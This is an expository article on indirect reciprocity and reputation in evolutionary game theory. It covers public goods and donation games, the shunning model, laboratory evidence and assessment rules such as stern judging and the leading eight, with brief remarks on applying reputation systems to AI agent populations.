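# Indirect reciprocity and reputation as an escape from second-order free riding

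## The second-order free-rider problem and how reputation enters it

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which agents help those who have helped others, so third parties reward good deeds. It depends on reputation, since third parties can reward only the help they have heard about. Biologists and economists developed the theory to explain why people cooperate with strangers, and it has drawn particular interest as a possible solution to a problem with punishment. A group can keep its members contributing to a common good by punishing those who hold back. But punishing takes effort or money, and every contributor benefits from it no matter who does it, so each does best by leaving it to someone else. A person who contributes to the common good but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Reputation allows a sanction that takes less effort or money, because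 members can simply stop helping the offender. Online marketplaces already use a crude version of this, through ratings that strangers consult before they trade, and the same design could be used for populations of AI agents that deal with one another and whose conduct affects people.

### The public goods game

The standard model of free riding is the public goods game. In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues studied a version in which each of five players may put one unit into a common pot. The pot then triples, and all five split it equally, including anyone who put nothing in.

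If all five players contribute, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each player takes 3, for a net gain of 2. If one player holds back while the other four contribute, the pot comes to 12 and each share to 2.4. The four contributors net 1.4, while the free rider keeps the whole 2.4, which is more than the 2 that contributing would have brought. Each unit in the pot returns only three fifths of a unit to the player who put it there, so every contributor loses 0.4 on the contribution, however many others contribute. If all five players hold back for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of 2.

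In laboratory experiments, many players begin by contributing a substantial part of their money, but this willingness often vanishes within a few rounds, according to *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, a review of theory and experiments (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005).

### Adding punishment

Costly punishment means paying a cost in order to lower another's payoff. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, every contributor may, after the pot has paid out, fine each free rider 1 unit, at a cost of 0.3 per fine to the one who imposes it. The payoffs in a group of five then look like this:

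| Group of five | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Four contributors, none of whom punishes; one free rider | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Three punishers, one other contributor, one free rider | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Two punishers, one other contributor, two free riders | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

When three players fine the free rider, the free rider's payoff drops from 2.4 to −0.6. Imposing the fine also lowers each punisher's payoff by 0.3, while the fourth contributor benefits from the same deterrent without punishing anyone. With two free riders in the group, the gap between the punishers and this contributor doubles to 0.6, so punishers fall further behind as the group's need for punishment grows.

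A lone free rider ends with 0.4 against two punishers and 1.4 against one. Both are less than the 2 from contributing, so one punisher is enough to deter free riding. Each punisher can therefore quit, save 0.3 and rely on the rest. But when the last one quits, free riding again yields more than contributing. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) describes the danger that second-order free riders drift into a regime based on coercion and subvert cooperation from within.

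None of this requires players to calculate. Evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics behind most of this work, assumes only that strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because offspring inherit them or because other players copy whoever is doing well. Its central test is whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that, once common, it earns more than any rare alternative. Contributing and punishing fails this test because it earns the same as contributing alone in a group without free riders, and less in a group with even one.

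Hauert and colleagues applied the payoffs above to a model population of 100, in which players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random. When everyone had to take part in the game, the population spent almost all its time with everyone free riding, even if it started with only punishers. While nobody free rides, punishers act and earn the same as contributors who would never punish, so these lenient contributors can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, free riders can spread.

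### Why mistakes make it worse

A defender of punishment might reply that a good deterrent rarely has to be used. If the threat makes everyone cooperate, punishers have nobody to fine, so being a punisher costs nothing.

This would be a fair answer if no one ever failed to contribute by accident. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd explain why such accidents undermine it. People who intend to contribute sometimes fall ill, forget or run short of means. Punishing each lapse lowers the payoffs of punishers but not of lenient contributors, so punishers, who would otherwise do equally well, steadily do worse. Their numbers fall until there are too few of them to keep real free riders out.

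Henrich and Boyd (2001) quantify the loss in *Why People Punish Defectors*. In a group of N members who all punish and all intend to contribute, but who each fail to contribute by mistake with a small probability e, a punisher falls behind a non-punisher by about N × e × φ per game. This is the expected number of lapses times φ, the cost of punishing one person. With five members, one lapse in twenty and a φ of 0.3, the loss is 0.075, which is small next to the 2 units the game yields. But the loss grows with the group, since in this model every punisher acts on every lapse. In a group of 100, the same figures give a loss of 1.5, more than the cost of contributing. Successful deterrence doesn't remove this loss, which always falls on the punishers.

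### Other ways out

Henrich and Boyd object that punishing non-punishers as well only moves the problem up a level, because this punishment also requires a sacrifice from whoever carries it out. Hauert and colleagues added such punishment to their model and found that it made little difference. Punishers, free riders and contributors who did not punish were seldom present together, so leniency was rarely visible.

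Henrich and Boyd propose conformist imitation, a tendency to copy whatever most people do. A weak tendency is enough when mistakes are rare, because the loss it has to outweigh is then small. If one contribution in twenty fails by accident and being punished lowers a person's payoff three times as much as punishing does, their formula implies that conformity needs less than 2 per cent of the weight in people's copying, with the rest going to copying success. Without punishment, conformity would need more than half the weight to sustain contributions.

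Sigmund and colleagues examine pooled punishment funds. Members pay for enforcement in advance, so anyone who skips the fee can be identified even when nobody has misbehaved. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues proposed a group selection explanation in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Where punishers are common, they rarely need to punish, so their disadvantage within the group is slight and competition between groups can outweigh it.

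Hauert and colleagues add to these the option of staying out of the game for a small safe income. With that option, punishers dominate the same population of 100 for 72 per cent of the time. When many players abstain, groups are small and punishing takes little from a player's payoff, which gives punishers a chance to spread. They concede that people cannot opt out of some common goods, such as a stable climate.

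These proposals may well describe parts of human history. In all of them, people lose something by punishing, and the proposals differ on whether fear of further punishment, habit, or the success of one's group makes up for that loss. Reputation instead changes how much the punisher loses.

### The donation game and standing

In the donation game, which is simpler than the common pot, one agent (the donor) can give up an amount c to provide another (the recipient) with a larger benefit b. Suppose c is 1, b is 2, and two agents each take a turn as donor. Each gains 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 2. An agent therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, and in a population where refusing has no later consequences, never helping is evolutionarily stable.

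Two agents who expect to meet many times can overcome this problem by each helping only as long as the other does. This strategy, called direct reciprocity, does not work between strangers who will never meet again, because an agent who is refused help has no later chance to withhold help in return.

Other people do have that chance if they know what happened. Suppose every agent carries a standing, a label of good or bad, and donors help only agents in good standing. Agents start out good and become bad if they refuse to help someone in good standing. Over ten turns as donor and ten as recipient, an agent that always helps gives up 10 and receives 20. An agent that never helps keeps the 10 but receives nothing once its label turns bad.

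How well informed do donors have to be? Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, gives the condition for a simple model in which a donor knows with probability q whether the recipient has refused someone before, and otherwise gives the benefit of the doubt. In a population of such donors, an agent that plays along earns b − c per round, counting one turn in each role. A lone agent that never helps pays nothing and still receives help from donors who have not heard about it, for an average of (1 − q)b. Playing along is better when b − c exceeds (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

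q > c/b.

If help is worth twice as much to the recipient as the donor gives up, donors must know the recipient's record more than half the time. If it is worth ten times as much, the minimum falls to about one time in ten. The more the recipient gains relative to what the donor gives up, the patchier the gossip about recipients can be without help breaking down.

People respond readily to this incentive. In the usual experiment, players repeatedly choose whether to give money to someone who will never be able to pay them back, and they see some of that person's past decisions. Nowak and Sigmund report that many players become more than twice as likely to give if they know others will hear of it. Some give generously even when nobody will hear of it, which the theory of reputation does not explain.

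### Where the idea came from

Economists and biologists reached this mechanism separately. The economist Robert Sugden, in *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), described a mutual aid game in which one randomly chosen member of a group needs help each round and the others can give it at a cost to themselves. Players help members in good standing, and they stay in good standing by giving that help.

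A year later, the biologist Richard Alexander made indirect reciprocity the foundation of *The Biology of Moral Systems*, claiming that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. According to Sigmund, Alexander had two mechanisms in mind. In the first, help travels in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. Later analysis found such circles fragile, because a single break stops the help from returning. In the second, C sees A help B and then chooses A as a partner. Alexander expected A and C to go on helping each other directly, but later modellers dropped that step and found that observation is enough to sustain help even when no pair meets twice.

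Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied what a community of self-interested agents can sustain when partners keep changing. He showed that cooperation can survive without reputations, even if agents know only what has happened to them personally. But Nowak and Sigmund point out that under this kind of enforcement, an agent that stops cooperating after one bad experience mostly hurts innocent people, and a single error can make cooperation collapse. Kandori's other result gives each agent a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes by fixed rules. With labels, a community can reach any outcome that benefits all its members. In one such scheme, the label records how many more rounds others should refuse to help an offender before the offender returns to good standing. Nowak and Sigmund caution that agreeing on the number of rounds seems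 to require an institution that can guarantee honest labels.

Biologists' work on these models grew rapidly after *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Agents in the paper's model carry a score that rises when they help and falls when they refuse, whoever the recipient is. This simplicity turned out to be a weakness. The paper showed that natural selection acting on individuals can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again and groups do not compete. The condition q > c/b also comes from this paper.

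### Paying to punish, saving by refusing

In the punishment game, a punisher spends 0.3 to take 1 from an offender. In the helping game, a donor who refuses to help an offender deprives them of 2, a larger loss than the punisher inflicts, and keeps the 1 that helping would have cost.

In the public goods game, a contributor who is lenient toward free riders saves the cost of fining them. In the donation game, leniency means helping people in bad standing at a cost of 1 each time, so the would-be second-order free rider ends up paying more. Mistakes add to a punisher's costs, but they give a player who withholds help from people in bad standing another chance to save. On this basis, Panchanathan and Boyd argued in 2004 that withholding help can sustain contributions to a common good.

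The advantage depends on observers treating the refusal as justified, so that a donor who turns away a recipient in bad standing keeps its own good standing. If observers lower a donor's standing for any refusal, the donor saves 1 today but risks losing help worth 2 tomorrow, and donors again have a reason to leave enforcement to others. Even a justified refusal saves the donor 1 but deprives the recipient of 2, and Panchanathan and Boyd accept that withholding aid lowers the group's average payoff. However, the loss falls on the offender, and no enforcer has to volunteer to bear it.

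## Making help conditional on contribution: the shunning model

In the donation game, a donor saves money by refusing to help, but the free riding that a group wants to stop is the failure to pay into the common pot. Nothing so far connects the two, because a donor who checks only whether people have helped others has no reason to care whether they paid into the pot. Panchanathan and Boyd connected the games by making a member's standing depend on conduct in both, so that anyone who fails to contribute also loses other members' help. Their model gives an exact condition for when that loss is large enough to deter free riding.

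### The contribution stage and the mutual aid stage

A large population splits at random into groups of n members, and each group goes through two stages.

The contribution stage happens once. Each member decides whether to pay a cost C to produce a benefit B, which the other n − 1 members share equally. Contributors get nothing back from their own contribution, so a member who considers only this stage never contributes. But B is larger than C, and if everyone contributes, each member gains B − C.

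The mutual aid stage repeats Sugden's game. In each period one member is in need, and each of the others can give that member a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. The game continues after each period with probability w, so it lasts 1/(1 − w) periods on average, which is 20 if w is 0.95 and five if w is 0.8. Afterwards, strategies spread according to their users' total payoff from both stages.

Everyone starts in good standing. Members who do not contribute fall into bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help a needy member in good standing also falls into bad standing, but can recover by helping someone in a later period. Refusing to help a needy member in bad standing is justified and does not affect the refuser's standing.

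Lifelong exclusion is a simplification, and Panchanathan and Boyd write that their results do not depend on it. The results do require that failing to contribute damage a member's standing more than a single failure to help does. Otherwise a member could skip the contribution, go without help for a period and still end up better off.

A member who intends to help someone in good standing fails to do so by mistake with probability e. Every member knows everything that the others in the group have done, including these failures. Panchanathan and Boyd call this assumption essential, because indirect reciprocity cannot evolve when information is poor.

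They compare four strategies:

- Defectors neither contribute nor help.
- Cooperators contribute and try to help every needy member, whatever that member's standing.
- Shunners contribute and try to help needy members in good standing, but never those in bad standing.
- Reciprocators do not contribute and pay no attention to who did. They help members who have helped others.

The Cooperator is the second-order free rider here, since it contributes but leaves it to the Shunners to withhold help.

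### When contributing pays

Suppose nearly everyone is a Shunner. A lone Defector saves C in the contribution stage and then gets no help for the rest of the game. Shunners keep Defectors out if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

The left side is a Shunner's total gain from mutual aid, and the right side is the contribution that a member has to make to get it. The terms on the left work as follows:

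- b − c is the net gain from receiving help once and giving it once.
- (n − 1)/n converts this into a gain per period. A member is needy in one period out of n, on average, and then has n − 1 potential helpers. In the other periods this member is one of the helpers.
- 1/(1 − w) is the average number of periods.
- 1 − e is the share of intended help that actually arrives.
- 1 − we is the share of periods in which the needy member is in good standing. Contributors are in bad standing if they failed to help by mistake in the period before, which has probability e. The factor w allows for the first period, which has no period before it.

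Panchanathan and Boyd illustrate the model with groups of 100 in which b is 2, c is 1, B is 10, C is 5 and one in twenty attempts to help fails. With w at 0.95, the left side is 0.99 × 19 × 1 × 0.9525, or about 17.9. This is well above 5, so shunning holds. If w drops to 0.8, the left side becomes 0.99 × 4.75 × 1 × 0.96, or about 4.5, and shunning fails.

| | 20 periods on average (w = 0.95) | 5 periods on average (w = 0.8) |
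|---|---|---|
| Gain from mutual aid | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Shunner's total: 10 − 5 + mutual aid | 22.9 | 9.5 |
| Lone Defector's total | 10 | 10 |

With these figures, mutual aid has to last about five and a half periods on average before contributing pays. Shunning punishes offenders only by withholding later help, so it is a weak threat in groups about to break up and against members about to leave.

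### Why mistakes help the Shunner

Cooperators and Shunners both contribute, and both help members in good standing. They differ only when the needy member is in bad standing. If everyone else is a Shunner, this happens when a member mistakenly failed to help in the previous period. The Cooperator then pays c to help, while the Shunner keeps the money and stays in good standing.

The Shunner's advantage over a Cooperator is therefore w × e × c, the probability of meeting a needy member in bad standing times the cost of helping one. In the example this is 0.95 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.0475 per period, and just under 1 unit over 20 periods. That is small compared with the 17.9 from mutual aid, but it only has to be greater than zero, which it is as long as mutual aid continues, helping has a cost and people occasionally fail to help. Under costly punishment, mistakes put the enforcers at a disadvantage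 instead.

Mistakes are still bad for the group. If nobody ever failed to help, mutual aid would be worth 19.8 to each member instead of 17.9. But without mistakes, Shunners and Cooperators would behave identically in a group with no free riders, and nothing would stop Cooperators from becoming more common by chance.

Panchanathan and Boyd left out mistakes of perception, in which members disagree about what somebody did, because including them made the mathematics intractable.

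### Harmful norms are just as stable

The benefit B cancels out of the condition because a lone Defector among Shunners receives the same 10 from the others' contributions as everyone else. Members contribute to avoid losing their group's help, and would do so even if their contributions achieved nothing.

Suppose B is 1 instead of 10, so that each member gives up 5 for a practice that returns 1. Each Shunner ends up with 1 − 5 + 17.9 = 13.9. If the whole group dropped the practice and kept the mutual aid, everyone would have 17.9. But a member who drops it alone keeps only the 1 that the others' contributions provide, so the practice survives even though it makes every member worse off.

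Panchanathan and Boyd conclude that a group can stabilise any behaviour this way if it costs less than mutual aid is worth, including norms for which B is smaller than C. Boyd and Richerson had already made the corresponding point about costly punishment in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. So a community's use of shunning to enforce a norm is no evidence that the norm does any good. It also follows that the norm could benefit only outsiders, such as people affected by a population of AI agents.

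### How shunning could get started

The condition applies when Shunners are already common. A population of Defectors is also stable, because a lone Shunner among them pays 5, gets nothing from anyone and does worse than they do.

In a mixture of the two, Shunners exchange help only with each other, so if they make up a share p of the population, each gains about 17.9 × p from mutual aid. This gain is more than 5 once p exceeds 28 per cent. Shunners die out below that share and take over above it.

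A small number of Shunners can still spread if they tend to end up in the same groups, as relatives do. Panchanathan and Boyd measure this tendency with a number r, which is 0 if groups form at random and 1 if everyone in a group uses the same strategy. Rare Shunners then share both the benefit of contributions and the mutual aid with a fraction r of their group, so they spread if r × (10 + 17.9) exceeds 5, which requires an r of about 0.18. If mutual aid lasts for 100 periods instead of 20, an r of about 0.05 is enough, so shunning can replace general selfishness much more easily in long-lasting groups.

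But Panchanathan and Boyd doubt that shunning would have replaced general selfishness directly. They think it more likely that people first helped each other without any link to collective action, as Reciprocators do. Shunners would then have had to establish themselves among Reciprocators, which is much harder than replacing general selfishness.

If we ignore mistakes, a lone Shunner in a large group of Reciprocators contributes 5 and no one else contributes. The Shunner therefore considers all the others to be in bad standing and refuses to help the first one who needs it. The Reciprocators don't regard contributing as a duty, so they think the Shunner has refused to help someone in good standing, and they stop helping the Shunner.

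Over 20 periods a Reciprocator gains 20 from mutual aid. The Shunner can expect 2 on average, for the chance that it is needy in the very first period, before it has refused anyone. After paying its contribution it is at −3, which is 23 behind. In general, the shortfall is

C + (wb − c)/(1 − w),

where the fraction is the mutual aid that the Shunner misses. With five periods instead of 20, the shortfall would be only 8. Longer mutual aid makes shunning harder to undermine once it is established, but it also makes it harder to introduce among people who already help each other.

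Grouping like with like does little to solve this. Panchanathan and Boyd considered groups of 30 and a contribution that costs 1 and produces 10. Even with this high return, rare Shunners can spread at a relatedness (r) of 0.25 only if mutual aid lasts fewer than about ten periods. Long-lasting mutual aid requires a higher r, for example 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings. They found similar results when a few members of a population that already shuns people over one collective action, such as clearing forest, try to switch to another, such as preserving it.

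Shunners can take over if chance or experimentation produces enough of them at once. They need less than half the population when the collective action is worthwhile and the stability condition holds. Groups of Shunners also earn more than groups of Reciprocators if B exceeds C, so competition between groups or imitation of the more successful ones can spread shunning. These are reasonable suggestions about human history, but the model doesn't show that any of them happened. The difficulty of getting enough Shunners at once largely disappears if somebody can set the rule for all members, as the operator of a marketplace can.

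### Contributors who never help

The four strategies leave out some obvious combinations. A member can contribute or not, and can behave in four ways during mutual aid, which makes eight strategies in all. Inaba and Takahashi (2019), in *Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, set out the full list:

| Conduct during mutual aid | Contributes | Does not contribute |
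|---|---|---|
| Never helps | Not in the original model | Defector |
| Tries to help everyone | Cooperator | Not in the original model |
| Helps people who have helped others, and ignores contributions | Not in the original model | Reciprocator |
| Helps only contributors in good standing | Shunner | Not in the original model |

The missing non-contributor strategies would not threaten an established population of Shunners. Shunners never help a non-contributor, however generous that person is afterwards, so a non-contributor does best by giving nothing, as the Defector does. The omission of two kinds of contributor is more serious.

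Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd had omitted members who accept aid but never give it. He presented a simplified version of the model in which cooperation breaks down once these second-round defectors enter the population, and concluded that the free-rider problem remained unsolved. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply, and the rules of their original model allow a direct test of the objection.

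In a group of Shunners with the figures used above, a member who contributes but never helps starts the mutual aid stage in good standing. This member loses that standing by refusing to help the first needy member, and never regains it because that would require helping someone. The member can realistically expect aid only if needy in the first period, and that chance is worth about 1.9. The member's total payoff is therefore 10 − 5 + 1.9, or 6.9, compared with 22.9 for a Shunner and 10 for a Defector. It is lower than even the Defector's because contributing takes away 5 and secures good standing for only one period.

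More generally, and again leaving mistakes aside, helping is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) to a Shunner in a large group, while never helping brings in b. Helping pays better if

w > c/b.

If b = 2 and c = 1, mutual aid only has to last more than two periods on average. This condition has the same form as q > c/b in the donation game, but the probability of another period replaces the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record.

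Fowler was right that the strategy of contributing but never helping was missing, but under the original rules it cannot spread among Shunners unless the period of mutual aid is very short. It would ruin the system if a single contribution secured good standing permanently, because a contributor who never helped would collect about 37.6 in aid and end up with 42.6, far more than a Shunner. Members therefore have to keep recording who helps whom after the contributions are made.

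### Contributors who go on helping free riders

The other type of free rider is harder to deal with. It contributes its share and helps people who have helped others, even if those people didn't contribute. Inaba and Takahashi call this second-order free rider the Cooperating-Reciprocator.

Yamagishi and Takahashi had already shown in a 1994 chapter, *Evolution of norms without metanorms*, that cooperation emerges if the agents who cooperate are assumed to be the ones who sanction. The shunning model builds in this link, because a Shunner both contributes and withholds help from non-contributors. It is less clear whether the two behaviors go together in real people. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, list experiments with conflicting results. One found a significant correlation between cooperating and punishing,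 another found none, and a third found that people who cooperated more were less inclined to refuse unfair offers.

If the link breaks, a population of Shunners can lose its protection unnoticed. As long as everybody contributes, there are no free riders to shun, so Cooperating-Reciprocators and Shunners behave identically and earn the same. The wec advantage doesn't favor Shunners, because Cooperating-Reciprocators also withhold aid from people who have failed to help. The share of Cooperating-Reciprocators can grow by chance, and once there are enough of them, Reciprocators who do not contribute can move in and still receive help.

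Inaba and Takahashi tested this in simulations with 100 players. The contribution stage used the same costs and benefits as the example above, and 20 rounds of the donation game followed. Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations, with 20 repetitions, and they counted a new strategy as having invaded if at least ten players were using it at the end. When players made mistakes, they did so 5 per cent of the time. The outcome depended on the kind of mistake:

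| Mistakes that occur | Shunners using the original rule for standing | Shunners who also condemn helping someone in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| In helping only | Cooperating-Reciprocators can spread | Cooperating-Reciprocators can spread |
| In helping and contributing | Shunners hold | Shunners hold |
| In helping and contributing, and in seeing what others did | Cooperating-Reciprocators can spread | Shunners hold |

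Accidental failures to contribute protect the Shunners because they reveal the difference between the strategies. Suppose Anna means to contribute and fails. Shunners refuse to help her, but Cooperating-Reciprocators still consider her in good standing, so they regard the refusals as unjustified and stop helping those Shunners. Other Shunners then see the Cooperating-Reciprocators withholding help from members in good standing, and stop helping them in return. Because Shunners are in the majority, this hurts the Cooperating-Reciprocators more.

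Panchanathan and Boyd left mistakes in contributing out of their model, arguing that these would complicate it without changing the results qualitatively. That may well be true for the strategies they studied, but shunning's survival against the Cooperating-Reciprocator depends on whether such mistakes occur.

Because Shunners identify Cooperating-Reciprocators indirectly, the Shunners' advantage becomes too small to protect them when players sometimes misread each other's actions. A stricter assessment rule restores that advantage by also taking good standing away from anyone who helps a person in bad standing. Shunners can then stop helping a Cooperating-Reciprocator as soon as it helps Anna, without waiting for the two groups to come into conflict. But even the stricter rule has no effect if everybody always contributes, since nobody then has a reason to refuse anyone help over a contribution.

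Inaba and Takahashi conclude that linking the two games is one of the most effective solutions to the free-rider problem. They never let users of different assessment rules compete, so their results support this only for populations in which everyone who pays attention to standing uses the same rule. They also started each simulation with a population of Shunners, and they agree with Panchanathan and Boyd that Shunners could not have established themselves in a population that did not already link the games.

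### A laboratory test

When Panchanathan and Boyd proposed the model, the threat of losing help had already sustained contributions in an experiment. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck published it in 2002 as *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*. They divided 114 first-year students into 19 groups of six. Each student started with 20 German marks, about £10 at the time, and played under a pseudonym behind a partition, so the others knew what a player had done but not who the player was.

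The groups played two games. In the public goods game, each player could put 2.50 marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six players. A contribution returned only 0.83 marks to the player who made it. In the helping game, each player was once a donor and once a potential recipient in every round. Giving cost the donor 2.50 marks and brought the recipient 4 marks, and the experimenters made sure that no recipient could repay the same donor. Before deciding, donors saw what the recipient had done in both games.

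Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the public goods game and then eight of the helping game. All groups then played four more rounds of the public goods game, but the experimenters told only about half of them that no more helping rounds would follow.

In the nine groups that began with eight consecutive public goods rounds, contributions fell steeply, as they usually do. In the alternating groups, contributions did not decline significantly over the same number of public goods rounds, and their average was far higher (p < 0.0002). The alternating groups also earned significantly more from the public goods game.

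Players who had refused to contribute were significantly more likely to be turned down when they next needed a donor. The final rounds provide even stronger evidence that this threat kept contributions up. Groups that knew there would be no more helping rounds contributed less and less, while groups that thought there might be more kept contributing. This held whether or not the groups had alternated before. The model also predicts this, since a member who expects no future mutual aid has nothing to lose by free riding.

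The students linked the two games without being told to. Even in the groups that had played the public goods game on its own first, people who had often refused to contribute tended to be refused help more often in the first helping round (average correlation 0.49). This suggests that shunning may be easier for people to start than it is for the model's lone Shunner. But the experimenters made it easy for the students by showing both records side by side, and the groups had no established custom of helping non-contributors for a newcomer to overcome.

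The experiment provides less evidence about what happened to the donors who refused. Milinski and colleagues point out that these donors needed no special urge to punish and saved 2.50 marks each time. But turning down a free rider added a refusal to the donor's giving history on the screen, and other players had to remember whom the donor had turned down to know that the refusal was justified.

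## Choosing a rule that lets agents refuse help without losing standing

The assessment rule, which assigns a new standing based on an observed action, determines whether a donor can refuse to help a free rider without losing good standing.

### Image scoring, simple standing and stern judging

The three best-known rules agree about recipients in good standing ("good recipients" for short). A donor who helps one earns good standing, and a donor who refuses one earns bad standing. The rules differ about recipients in bad standing:

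| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring depends only on what the donor did. The table simplifies image scoring's running score to two labels. Simple standing (a close relative of Sugden's rule) and stern judging also require observers to know the recipient's standing. Stern judging labels donors bad for helping a bad recipient, as did the stricter rule that protected Shunners when players misread each other's actions.

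### Two tests for a rule

A rule works only if donors do best by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) reduces this condition to comparing the cost of helping with the value of the standing that helping brings.

Let R(X,A) be the probability that observers judge a donor good after action A toward a recipient of standing X. X is G (good) or B (bad), and A is C (helping) or D (refusing). Δv is the value of good standing, meaning how much more an agent in good standing can expect to earn in the long run than one in bad standing. The rule has to pass a helping test,

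[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] Δv > c,

and a refusal test,

[R(B,C) − R(B,D)] Δv < c.

Each bracket is how much helping changes the donor's chance of good standing. Multiplying it by Δv gives the reputational gain from helping. This gain has to exceed the cost of helping when the recipient is good, but it has to be smaller than the cost when the recipient is bad, or donors will help people they are supposed to refuse.

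For the three rules above, Δv equals b. An agent keeps its standing until its next turn as donor, when a new judgement replaces the old one. If it is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, it will be a recipient once, on average, before that turn. As a recipient, it gets b if its standing is good and nothing otherwise.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the tests come out as follows:

| | Helping test (must exceed 1) | Refusal test (must be below 1) | Donor's net gain from refusing a bad recipient |
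|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, passes | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, fails | −1 |
| Simple standing | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, passes | (1 − 1) × 2 = 0, passes | +1 |
| Stern judging | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, passes | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, passes | +3 |

Image scoring fails because refusing to help a bad recipient saves an agent 1 but loses it standing worth 2. Agents therefore do better by helping everybody, which makes them second-order free riders. If everyone does this, good standing no longer brings extra help, so its value, Δv, falls to zero and nobody has a reason to help. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur, whereas a standing rule can.

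Milder penalties do not fix image scoring. If a rule depends only on the donor's action, both brackets contain the same number, and that number times Δv cannot be both above c and below it. If observers forgive half of all refusals, each bracket is 0.5 and the reputational gain from helping is 1, equal to c. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a rule an equalizer, because any rare strategy earns the same as everyone else. Donors no longer lose by refusing bad recipients, but they don't gain either, so agents who help everyone or no one can become more common by chance. To do better, observers have to know whom the donor refused.

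A rule can pass both tests and still be a poor choice. One example is a rule that gives bad standing to every donor who meets a bad recipient, whether or not the donor helps. The helping test still gives 2 and the refusal test gives 0, so the rule is stable. But if observers occasionally mislabel good donors as bad and bad donors as good, equally often, bad standing spreads until half the population has it, and donors refuse half of all requests.

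### The leading eight

A useful rule therefore has to be stable and keep nearly everyone cooperating when errors are rare. In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for such rules among those that could depend on the donor's standing as well as the recipient's. With two possible standings for the donor, two for the recipient and two actions, observers have eight situations to judge, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Pairing each with any of 16 action rules gives 4,096 combinations. Eight met the requirements, and researchers now call these the leading eight.

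Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that all eight share:

- Maintenance of cooperation: good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Identification of defectors: donors who refuse good recipients become bad.
- Justified punishment: good donors may refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Apology and forgiveness: bad donors regain good standing by helping good recipients.

These principles settle five of the eight situations. The other three can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules:

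| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

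Under Standing and Consistent Standing, a bad donor does best to help even a bad recipient, because only helping restores the donor's standing. Under the other six rules, a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient.

Another sixteen rules, the secondary sixteen, also support full cooperation when errors are rare, but they are more lenient because they let a bad donor regain good standing even if it refuses to help a good recipient. An agent in bad standing then misses help worth b but saves the c that a good agent would have spent on helping, so good standing is worth only b − c. The helping test becomes b − c > c, or b > 2c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the lenient rules just fail this test. The leading eight need only b > c, because they require a bad donor to help a good recipient before it regains good standing.

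### How much error the rules can tolerate

Earlier derivations assumed that errors are vanishingly rare. The conditions in Glynatsi and colleagues hold at any error rate, and for simple standing and stern judging they reduce to

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − f)].

Here μ is the probability that observers assign the wrong label, e the probability that intended help fails, and f the probability that a refusal is mistaken for help. Wrong labels count double because some donors who helped are denied good standing and some who refused receive it. Failed help makes good standing less valuable because some of the help it should bring never arrives.

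If all three probabilities are 5 per cent, help has to be worth about 1.23 times its cost for the two rules to be stable. At 10 per cent, it has to be worth 1.54 times its cost. When help is worth twice its cost, as in the running example, the rules remain stable until all three probabilities reach about 15 per cent.

The two rules have the same threshold, which is surprising because many earlier simulations found stern judging to be the most successful of the eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging has an advantage because deviators lose more under it. They calculated the average payoff of agents who depart from the prescribed behaviour and found a wider gap under stern judging. The worked example shows the same pattern. Under stern judging, a donor who helps a bad recipient ends up 3 worse off than one who refuses, but under simple standing the difference is only 1. Stern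 judging should therefore drive out lenient donors faster, although it tolerates no more error.

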